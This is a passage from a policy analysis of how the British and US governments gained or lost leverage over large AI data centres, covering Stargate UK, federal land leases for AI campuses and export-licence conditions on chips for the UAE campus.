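Stargate UK followed in September, during a state visit by Trump. OpenAI announced it with Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres. Nscale would install the chips at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England, and OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 later. *Offtake* means buying a project's output. OpenAI had not promised to buy any, so Nscale could not have used the announcement as proof of income when seeking a bank loan.

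The project was also small by American standards. If the chips drew as much power as Nvidia's H100, 8,000 of them would need about 10 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 40, excluding cooling. Newer chips use more power. Abilene's planned capacity is about 1,200 megawatts.

Cobalt Park was to be part of an *AI Growth Zone*, an area where the British government tries to speed up the building of data centres. A zone can offer:

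- help with planning permission
- priority for a grid connection
- cheaper electricity in places where extra demand relieves the grid

In late 2025 the British government planned an electricity discount of about £14 per megawatt-hour for the north-east, starting in 2027. A site drawing 40 megawatts all year would use about 350,000 megawatt-hours, so it would save roughly £4.9 million.

Most of the conditions concern whether a site is practical. The government asked applicants for land, local support and a realistic route to at least 500 megawatts by 2030. It did not require them to accept model testing or reserve computing time for public use. It could have added such requirements at little extra cost, because a company that wants the discount every year has a reason to keep meeting the conditions. For example, a zone could offer the full discount only to sites that pass an annual security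 inspection. A developer with a choice of countries might go elsewhere, but £4.9 million a year is probably too little to determine where it trains a frontier model.

Britain has enforceable powers over these sites, but none of them came from the memorandum. Councils can attach conditions to planning permission that bind later owners. Ministers can review some purchases of AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act. They also designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which helps officials plan for emergencies but does not by itself let them inspect the centres. A bill introduced in November 2025 was meant to fill part of that gap by putting large data centres under cyber-security regulation.

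OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted a company statement saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the regulation concerned copyright, and that OpenAI gave no timetable for restarting. Bloomberg linked the pause to spending cuts before OpenAI's planned share sale. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may also have contributed. British industrial electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September, so its price is a weak explanation for the pause seven months later.

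The government had few options. It could not sue, because OpenAI had promised only to explore. It could withhold the zone's benefits, but OpenAI did not need them if it wasn't building. It could offer cheaper power or a more favourable copyright law, but that would mean conceding more for a project it had already announced. Or it could help Nscale find another customer, since Nscale had planned the sites and other companies also needed chips.

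The most useful alternative would have been for the government to become a customer, for example by contracting with Nscale for 2,000 of the chips. It would then have had access to computing time whether or not OpenAI came. This would have cost public money, and an endorsement is attractive partly because it doesn't. The electricity discount limited the loss, because a site that uses no electricity gets no discount.

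### Informal influence

Supporters of endorsement can reasonably reply that contracts are slow to write, and that companies often do what a friendly government asks without one. A chief executive who has stood beside the president will take his calls, and may give up some profit to stay on good terms. Semafor's reporter wrote that Trump had proved "a hard person for companies to say no to". If that is right, the White House got more from Stargate than a list of its enforceable rights would show.

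The best evidence for this view is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June 2026, OpenAI delayed the model's full public launch at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The government thus influenced safety at the layer that matters most, and OpenAI appears to have complied without a court order.

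The endorsement is hard to believe, though. Earlier that month, the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had then disabled them worldwide. Lutnick's department ran the controls, which were still in force when OpenAI agreed to wait. Altman could see what might happen if he refused, so the request had a legal threat behind it. Anthropic was not one of Stargate's founding partners, and the government affected its releases more than OpenAI's.

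Requests without such a legal threat did worse. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rebuffed the idea of handing over shares, even though the president had publicly supported it. Stargate's partners left the venture he had announced unstaffed. Britain had a memorandum, a designated zone and a state visit, but OpenAI still paused its project there. A short launch delay also costs a company much less than a data centre, so informal pressure may work only for small favours. There are too few cases to separate the effect of cost from that of the legal threat.

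Britain's memorandum may have been more useful for getting information. OpenAI agreed to share technical work on safety with the AI Security Institute, and the pause did not require it to stop. A company has its own reasons to cooperate with expert testers, who may find faults before its customers do. But the company can decide which models to share and when, and a government that learns of a danger this way still needs a law to act on it.

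Endorsing a company also gives it influence over the government. Mallaby describes how Lutnick, after the government bought a stake in Intel, called the heads of other technology companies to ask them to consider Intel's chips. In Britain, ministers had publicly tied their growth zone in the north-east to OpenAI, so when the company paused the project and blamed energy prices and copyright rules, it put pressure on them to change both.

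## AI data centres on US federal land

The White House gained no rights over Stargate by announcing it, but when a company builds on federal land, officials can put their demands into the lease. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites to AI companies on terms that included model testing. Six months later President Trump revoked that order but kept the plan to lease the land. The government owned the land under both presidents, so the difference in terms comes almost entirely from what each president chose to ask for.

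### Biden's conditions

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It told each department to find at least three sites, if possible, for data centres able to develop a roughly state-of-the-art model. Companies would own the data centres and pay for everything, including environmental reviews, power lines, market rent and eventual demolition. In return, federal agencies would speed up permits and help the companies find spare grid capacity.

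The departments were to write these terms into the leases:

| Matter | What the company would have to do | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including for model weights | Firm |
| Model testing | Sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models for national-security and other serious risks | Firm duty to sign, but no stated power to block a model |
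| Ownership | Report its investors, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk | Firm |
| Chips | Buy "an appropriate share" of its advanced chips from US factories, or follow an approved plan to make that possible | Loose |
| Electricity | Secure enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | Firm |
| Government use | Sell the government access to models for national security, at market rates or better | Firm, but the government pays |
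| Small firms | Plan to rent out computing power that frontier training didn't need | A plan only |

The order's labour requirements were weaker still. Applicants had to describe how they would use "high labor standards", such as paying prevailing wages and hiring apprentices, and the departments would consider the answers when choosing winners. But the order did not list labour among the required lease terms, so a winner could have dropped its promises unless officials wrote them into the lease.

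The testing term covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a company that trained a model on private land and later served it from a federal site would have had to cooperate. But the memorandum was only meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". If the institute had found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the company could still have released it, unless the memorandum said otherwise.

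### Who would have enforced them

An executive order instructs agencies rather than companies, so a company would have had to follow these terms only after signing a lease that contained them. The agencies also had some discretion, because the order required each term only to the extent that it was lawful and the secretaries thought it served national security or the public interest.

Once a company had signed a lease, the Defense or Energy Department could have enforced it as landlord. The order also told the Defense Department to issue security rules for computing hardware within a year, with penalties for violations, and told the Energy Department to impose substantially the same rules on its own sites. The penalties would have been useful because a landlord whose only remedy is eviction will overlook most breaches.

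The order would not necessarily have applied to the company training the models. It defined the private parties as those that signed a contract with one of the two departments, and it made whoever owned or operated the data centre responsible for testing. At a site with as many layers as River Bend, that might not have been the AI developer. The departments could have avoided this by requiring the AI developer to sign too. They would probably have known who it was, because applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned.

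The Energy Department never leased a site on these terms. The order set a deadline of 30 June 2025 for announcing winners, but the department did not open its first competition until September, after Trump had revoked the order.

### What Trump's order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025. Section 4 revokes Biden's order (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

The new order offers help to any "Qualifying Project". A data-centre project qualifies if it meets one of four tests:

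- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

The help could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments, as well as faster permits. Each would give the government another contract in which to set conditions. The order sets no conditions on model testing or weight security. It says agencies should identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", which leaves them to decide what that means.

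Trump's order also weakened the government's bargaining power as a landlord. Biden had reserved the faster permits for federal sites, but a Qualifying Project can get them on private land. A developer can now get much of the help without accepting the government's lease terms, so a future president who wanted to bring back the testing requirement would have less to offer in exchange.

### Four sites, two selections

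The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four of them in July. All four belong to its nuclear complex.

| Site | Call for proposals | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | No selection appears to have been announced |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 30 September 2025 | Department turned down the proposals for now, August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 30 September 2025 | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease, 20 July 2026 |
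| Paducah, Kentucky | November 2025 | Brookfield and NextEra selected, 29 July 2026 |

The department had identified nearly 44,000 acres in Idaho and planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

Paducah is the largest of the announced projects. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will supply it. Private investors will put in more than $100 billion, and construction should finish in 2031. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation, which would probably have broken Biden's clean-power term unless the plants captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. The announcement doesn't name an AI developer or mention any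 conditions on testing models or protecting their weights.

Savannah River is at an earlier stage. NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, powered first by gas and later by nuclear energy (NNSA, 2026). It said this was not a final lease award.

The department received proposals for Oak Ridge and then declined them. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the only reason a spokesman gave was that the department wanted to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. So in late August 2026, a month after the Paducah announcement, the department still had a lease to finish at Paducah.

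### The terms on offer at Oak Ridge

No signed lease for any of the four sites appears to be public. The most detailed terms are in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited bids for about 245 acres at Oak Ridge. A tenant might have negotiated away some of these opening terms, but they are the best evidence of what the department wanted from a private data centre after Trump removed Biden's conditions.

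Officials could enter the data centres at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. They could inspect fences and server rooms, but the right to enter would not alone entitle them to examine the models or usage records on the computers.

**Security.** Bidders had to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department would refine it with the winner, review it throughout the lease and demand changes if new risks appeared. The department could end the lease if the tenant could not reduce a serious risk enough. The clause relied on "existing standards" and did not mention model weights, although a plan against cyber theft would presumably protect them.

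Trump's Energy Department required bidders to be American companies under majority American ownership and control. They had 15 business days to report any change that affected their disclosures about foreign connections. The department could exclude a person or company from the project, or end the lease, and its decisions on foreign influence could not be appealed. These rules were at least as strict as those in Biden's order.

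A bidder could offer computing time to the department or its researchers, but did not have to. The department did not promise to buy any, and the project had to be viable without government money, apart from a possible federal loan.

**Default.** The request said the government could terminate "under certain conditions", which the lease would define. It set no scale of penalties for smaller breaches.

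At the end of the lease, the tenant would have to demolish whatever the department told it to and restore the land, with a bond to cover the cost. The department could instead keep buildings and other improvements without paying for them. The owners of the chips would probably take them, since they are easy to unplug and not part of the building.

The request's general lease requirements did not include model testing. Security requirements therefore survived the change of president much better than safety requirements did, perhaps because the Energy Department has long guarded nuclear sites and already had officials who knew which security measures to ask for.

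Even so, security had little weight in choosing a winner. The department scored bids on five factors and gave the most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, itself one of the two least important factors. Officials could reject a bidder with an unacceptable plan, but a bidder with an adequate plan who offered a high rent could beat one with excellent security.

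The tenant needed the department's written approval for any sublease, and the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason". Under this ordinary property clause, officials could have made safety testing of models a condition of subletting a building to an AI developer. The tenant might have argued that a lack of testing was not a justifiable reason to refuse, or avoided the clause by running the machines itself and selling computing time, which is not obviously a sublease.

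### Why the lease matters more than the landlord

Before a lease is signed, the department can refuse every bid, as it did at Oak Ridge, and the developer has spent little and can look elsewhere. Afterwards the developer is more vulnerable in one way, because it cannot move a billion-dollar building. Its lenders therefore will not finance the building until the lease limits what the department can demand, so the department signs away most of its leverage in the lease.

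Some of the Oak Ridge terms would have slowed that loss. The tenant would have needed the department's approval to pledge the lease or the project's income as collateral. Project finance depends on such pledges, so officials could have asked for concessions when the tenant arranged its loans, months after signing. The power to revise the security plan would have lasted for the whole lease. A bank would probably resist both terms, and would especially resist a right to end the lease over a finding that nobody could appeal.

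A government can also lose leverage before it signs a deal. The Energy Department publicly celebrated a $100 billion investment in Paducah before it had finished the lease, and Brookfield's negotiators know that walking away would now embarrass the department. At Savannah River, officials made a smaller announcement and said clearly that talks could fail, which leaves them in a somewhat better position.

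A landlord's demands also have a ceiling, which depends on what else the developer could do:

highest cost of terms a developer will accept = value of the federal site − value of its best private site

Fluidstack's lease at River Bend works out at about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt campus would bring in roughly $1.9 billion a year before costs. A developer that could open a year sooner by using federal land could therefore accept testing and security terms costing tens of millions of dollars and still be much better off. Without that time saving, even cheap terms might lead it to build elsewhere.

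### Would strict terms have driven developers away?

Biden's terms applied only on federal land, so the argument against them is that a company that disliked them could build elsewhere. Developers were already building in places such as Abilene, where no landlord required model tests or clean power matched hour by hour. If a company did the same, the government would be left with unused land and no influence over the model. Bidders do sometimes refuse public terms, as they did in South Korea's first tenders for a national computing centre.

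The usual argument for federal sites is that they offer scarce power and faster permits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) suggests a trade in which AI companies could be more open with the government about the systems they use internally, in exchange for energy and help with security.

Federal land speeds up permitting less than it might seem, because a federal agency must consider the environmental effects before leasing land, whereas a data centre on private land often needs no federal review unless it requires a federal permit or money. In Idaho, the Department of Energy said it would make liberal use of exemptions that shorten these reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, but this mostly removes a delay that comes with federal land. The process has also been slow so far. The department took a year after naming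 the four sites to select developers at two of them.

Some federal sites offer developers more infrastructure than others. Paducah already has transmission lines, water and fibre connections, which could save years, but NextEra still has to build the power plants. The Idaho site offers less, because the department will not let developers use its own electricity network or its federal water rights. Applicants there must also pay all the project's costs, including decommissioning, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Part of the Oak Ridge site has an unusual drawback. It is the footprint of K-25, a wartime uranium plant that covered 44 acres, and the department expected any new building there to convey the size of the old one.

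Freedom from local zoning may be worth more than either. Local zoning rules do not apply to one of the two Oak Ridge tracts, although the department expected them to apply to the other. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year bans on data centres, but the bans do not cover the city of Oak Ridge. After the industry's losses in the November 2026 ballot measures, a site that a county cannot block should be more attractive, and the government could ask for more in return.

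The department could not freely add other benefits to make strict terms more acceptable. It can lend up to 80% of the eligible costs of some energy projects, but a rule against double benefits may restrict a loan if the borrower also gets cheap federal land or depends on selling to federal agencies. A government acting as landlord, lender and customer at the same site would need lawyers to keep the three deals separate.

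Some of Biden's conditions could plausibly have driven developers away, but the argument is weak for others. Hourly clean power was expensive and hard to arrange by the end of 2027, so that requirement may well have put bidders off. Testing was much cheaper, and OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily signed testing agreements with the same institute in August 2024. Companies also bid at Oak Ridge despite strict rules on security and ownership. The department never asked those bidders to accept model testing, however, so it isn't certain that they would have.

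The companies selected in 2026 build campuses and power plants and do not develop frontier models. A testing clause would have little direct effect on Brookfield or Amentum, but it could deter some of the AI developers they hope to attract as tenants. The federal government has since pursued pre-release testing by other means, which apply wherever a company trains its models. If every leading developer had to accept tests anyway, the same clause in a lease would deter almost nobody. The negotiations with Amentum are the department's best remaining chance to add a testing clause.

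## The UAE–US AI campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts the campus in Abu Dhabi, and a company close to its rulers is building it. The US government owns nothing there, but it can decide whether the machines arrive, because the best AI chips are American designs and American law controls where they go, even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department owned the land but had no special say over the chips a tenant might install.

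### The campus and its companies

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a data centre there to respond quickly. The plan reserved the computing power for American *hyperscalers* (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers.

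G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so American officials who negotiate with G42 are in practice negotiating with the state.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that shares its name with OpenAI's American projects. Chavez (2025) describes each company's role in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). G42 owns and pays for the cluster, and its subsidiary Khazna probably builds it. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies supply and run the models, software and cloud services. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost at $30 billion and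 said the first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

Published figures for the number of chips conflict. Chavez expected the first phase to hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, whereas the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates a gigawatt needs roughly 500,000. At the institute's ratio, 100,000 chips would use 200 megawatts, so Chavez's figure may describe only the first instalment.

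Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The agreement reserved no computing time for either government.

### What a chip licence can require

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences for chips. The applicant is the exporter, usually the company shipping the chips rather than the data centre's operator. The application names the end users and the *ultimate consignee* (the party that takes final delivery). Officials can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions, which the exporter must pass on to the parties that have to follow them.

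The conditions on chip exports to the Gulf are secret. Chavez expected them to bar Chinese technology and staff, and to require usage logs, audits and access for American inspectors. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China shows in more detail what a licence can require. The Bureau of Industry and Security required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. The recipient had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter also had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

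Physical security can be a condition too. In 2024 the bureau opened its *validated end-user* programme to data centres. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, an operator that meets strict physical and cyber-security standards can receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. As with a nuclear site licence, the operator has to satisfy the regulator before the controlled goods arrive. Chavez found no Gulf operator that had joined, perhaps because the standards were demanding, or because both governments preferred to negotiate each deal separately.

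A company that breaks export law can face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so diverting a $1 billion shipment could cost it $2 billion. Individuals who break the law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. The bureau can also revoke the licence, refuse the next one, or put the company on the *Entity List*, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. A foreign company with few American assets might ignore a fine, so losing next year's chips would be a much stronger deterrent.

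Export law also covers later transfers of a chip, both within the UAE and out of it, so it binds a second owner who has signed nothing, whereas each landlord's condition in the River Bend leases had to pass through a chain of contracts. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because the chip and the evidence are both in Abu Dhabi.

### Who runs the machines

Microsoft's deal with G42 has the tightest known terms of any in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the companies, written with input from the US and UAE governments. It commits them to follow US export law and guard against diversion, and a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek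 financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in UAE courts. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres, with limits on who may use them.

Chavez compared this arrangement with three deals from 2025. Two of them involve Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Deal | Who controls the building | Who runs the machines | Special oversight as of October 2025 |
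|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Assurance agreement with penalties |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected) | A general framework between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own models | None disclosed |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

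American influence depends more on who operates the computers than on ownership. G42 owns the building in both Emirati deals, but Microsoft still has day-to-day control of its part. Microsoft can see which customers are using its cloud and cut one off the same day, and American courts can punish Microsoft if it breaks the law. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to Humain but doesn't operate them. If Humain trained a model that worried American officials, they might not learn of it until the company announced it.

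But an American operator's interests can differ from the US government's. Microsoft has a stake in G42 and wants the partnership to succeed. Chavez warns that American firms might change their positions on governance or human rights to keep access to Gulf money. Microsoft's agreement also seems to cover only the machines it runs, so G42 could run workloads in the next hall that the joint committee has no right to examine.

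### From framework to exemption

Days before the campus announcement, the Trump administration said it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most countries. Older rules still required licences for exports to the UAE, so Trump could announce the deal while his officials withheld the licences for the chips. This gave the US government much more control than it had over the American Stargate venture, which it had only endorsed.

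According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly used the delay to press the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, and approved sales only afterwards. On 19 November 2025 it authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Running 35,000 of these chips takes roughly 70 to 100 megawatts, at most a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity. Selling chips in small lots is an effective way to enforce conditions, because a buyer who breaks them may not get the next lot.

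The Middle East Institute argued that the department should publish its requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, because chips lose much of their value while awaiting approval. This was good regulatory advice, but less attractive if the department was negotiating and wanted to keep the UAE unsure what else it had to do.

The bureau gave up most of this leverage in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the new rule, which moved the UAE into the export category used for close American allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted shipments where the ultimate consignee and all the end users are on an approved list:

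| Recipient in the UAE | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The defence ministry or another government agency | No |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, but the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, the Emirati investment firm | Yes, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
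| A state-owned oil company | Yes, unless it gets onto the list |
| An Emirati start-up | Yes, unless it gets onto the list |

An unlisted company can apply to join, and the commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role.

*Just Security* described the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is about right for the number of chips they can buy, but separate controls on how the chips are used still apply, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. For example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that G42 will use the chips to train a model for China's military intelligence services.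 Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) similarly cautioned that press reports of "licence-free" trade had simplified a rule with many conditions.

If G42 takes delivery of the chips for Stargate UAE and its approval lapses at the April 2027 deadline, later shipments would need a licence even though OpenAI and Oracle remain approved, because every recipient has to be on the approved list.

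### What Washington received

The administration presented the exemption partly as a reward. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to stop the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match investment in its own campus with investment in American AI infrastructure. The bureau put the UAE's existing investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an Emirati minister said the decision recognized the country's own export controls.

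There is also a strategic case for supplying American chips. If the Gulf had built its data centres with Huawei's chips, the United States would have had no licence to grant or withhold. Chavez thinks that some technology will inevitably leak in any overseas project, but that handing the market to China would be worse. Before 2026, G42 responded to American pressure by removing Huawei equipment and selling its shares in Chinese technology companies.

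Critics reply that Washington could have asked for much more. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written while the 2025 terms were still under negotiation, suggested demands such as having the Gulf states restrict their investments in Chinese AI or replace Chinese cloud services. TAMM, an Emirati government platform, ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. The article also noted that after G42 sold its Chinese holdings, another fund under Sheikh Tahnoun took control of them, which makes the sale less impressive.

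The UAE promised in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times. But *Just Security* found no new security commitments or visible concessions on China in July 2026. The investment promise that accompanied the exemption also repeated one the UAE had made 14 months earlier, so it gave the US nothing new.

A private payment may also help explain the deal. *Just Security* reports that, before the first chip approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency business founded by relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the payment bought the approvals, but it makes it harder to tell whether officials judged the UAE's safeguards to be adequate, especially since they never published the conditions.

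The critics have the stronger argument on control. Matching investment may be good for the American economy, but an Emirati-funded data centre in Texas gives Washington no information about one in Abu Dhabi. The main exception is the requirement that G42 become a US company, which could give the US government more power over it than any licence condition. However, the rule does not define a US company. *Just Security* reported a promise that American investors would own most of G42, which would be a real change, unlike registering the company in Delaware with the same people in charge.

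The US government bargained over China and money, and appears to have left safety out of the negotiations. None of the published terms, before or after July 2026, requires anyone to test the models trained on the campus.

### Once the chips have arrived

A chip is easy to control because whoever holds it can unplug it, as Sastry and colleagues argued. Once the chips are delivered to Abu Dhabi, G42 or its American tenants hold them, and the US government can only threaten those companies with consequences.

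The US government's best threat is to stop future chip sales. Nvidia regularly releases better chips, so a campus that could not buy them would soon fall behind. The threat is strongest while the campus is growing, and it would weaken if China learned to make comparable chips in large numbers. Cutting off G42 would also hurt Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle, and could worsen relations with an ally in wartime. Chavez notes that this kind of penalty comes only after the damage has happened.

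The bureau also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to look for diversion. A small team can count chips in a rack, but it needs logs to find out what 100,000 of them computed last month. If a licence required the operator to keep those logs, and new shipments no longer need a licence, the operator may have no duty to keep logs for the new machines.

Another risk is *drift*, which Chavez described in 2025 as a weakness of licensing. A data centre might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, extra cooling, and another building. Each step looks minor and follows the rules, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials assessed. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to make the same additions in one order without any new assessment.

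American officials have also been reluctant to shut down machines already in use. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever those companies were located. But genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

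Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to the bureau's 2009 advice, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export because no goods or software changed hands. Officials could forbid remote use as a condition of a chip licence, but only where the exporter needed a licence. *Just Security* therefore warned that the July exemption had also removed limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres.

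A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, or in other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so:

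12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Those 760 chips would draw about 1 megawatt, excluding cooling, on a campus planned for 5,000 megawatts. The limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model, but a Chinese start-up could still rent a few racks. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between buildings, because the rule counts data centres linked to work together as one.

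The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If G42 installed chips for an Emirati bank and later transferred them to a business serving a large Chinese customer, the transfer could need a licence, even if the new holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Being on the July list does not exempt G42 from the new rule. The list waives the licence requirement based on destination but not the controls on how chips are used, and the bureau put the new rule among those controls. So the objection that China could freely rent chips in Abu Dhabi was reasonable in July but is much weaker now.

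Enforcement depends heavily on what companies know. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. A Chinese developer could hide behind a front company in a third country, and a busy cloud operator has little reason to investigate thoroughly. The threshold also applies only to customers with Chinese links, so any other company could use the whole campus to train a dangerous model without triggering the rule.

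The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower export status. This is a serious threat to the UAE, which could lose the status it gained in July. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting duties. It did not add them for the UAE.

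The November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media videos. It also removed an export classification for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, and that the aim was to bring remote access into line with the rules on shipping chips. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 2027, so the bureau may still change the details. Export law can also apply to finished models, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed, but the November rule concerns hardware.

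### A remark is not a rule

Four days after that rule took effect, Hale (2026) reported in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* that Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres abroad. Such a ban would hit Abu Dhabi hard, because the 2025 plan gave four-fifths of the chips to American companies, and OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run Stargate UAE.

The remark did not change anyone's legal duties. Under the July rule, exporters can still ship chips to Microsoft in the UAE without a licence. A ban would need a legal text that defined an AI data centre, specified how the ban applied to unfinished ones and set penalties. The ban would also contradict a policy that the same administration adopted four months earlier.

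Investors and lenders still have to take a president's passing comment more seriously than they would in most industries, because US export rules can change unusually fast. US law exempts these rules from the normal requirement to consult the public first. The July rule took effect on the 10th, four days before its official publication. The UAE could lose its privileges as quickly as it gained them.

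### Missiles and drones

Chip licences protect against theft, smuggling and misuse, but not against military attack, a danger the campus faced in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

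Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in April, when they released a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked.

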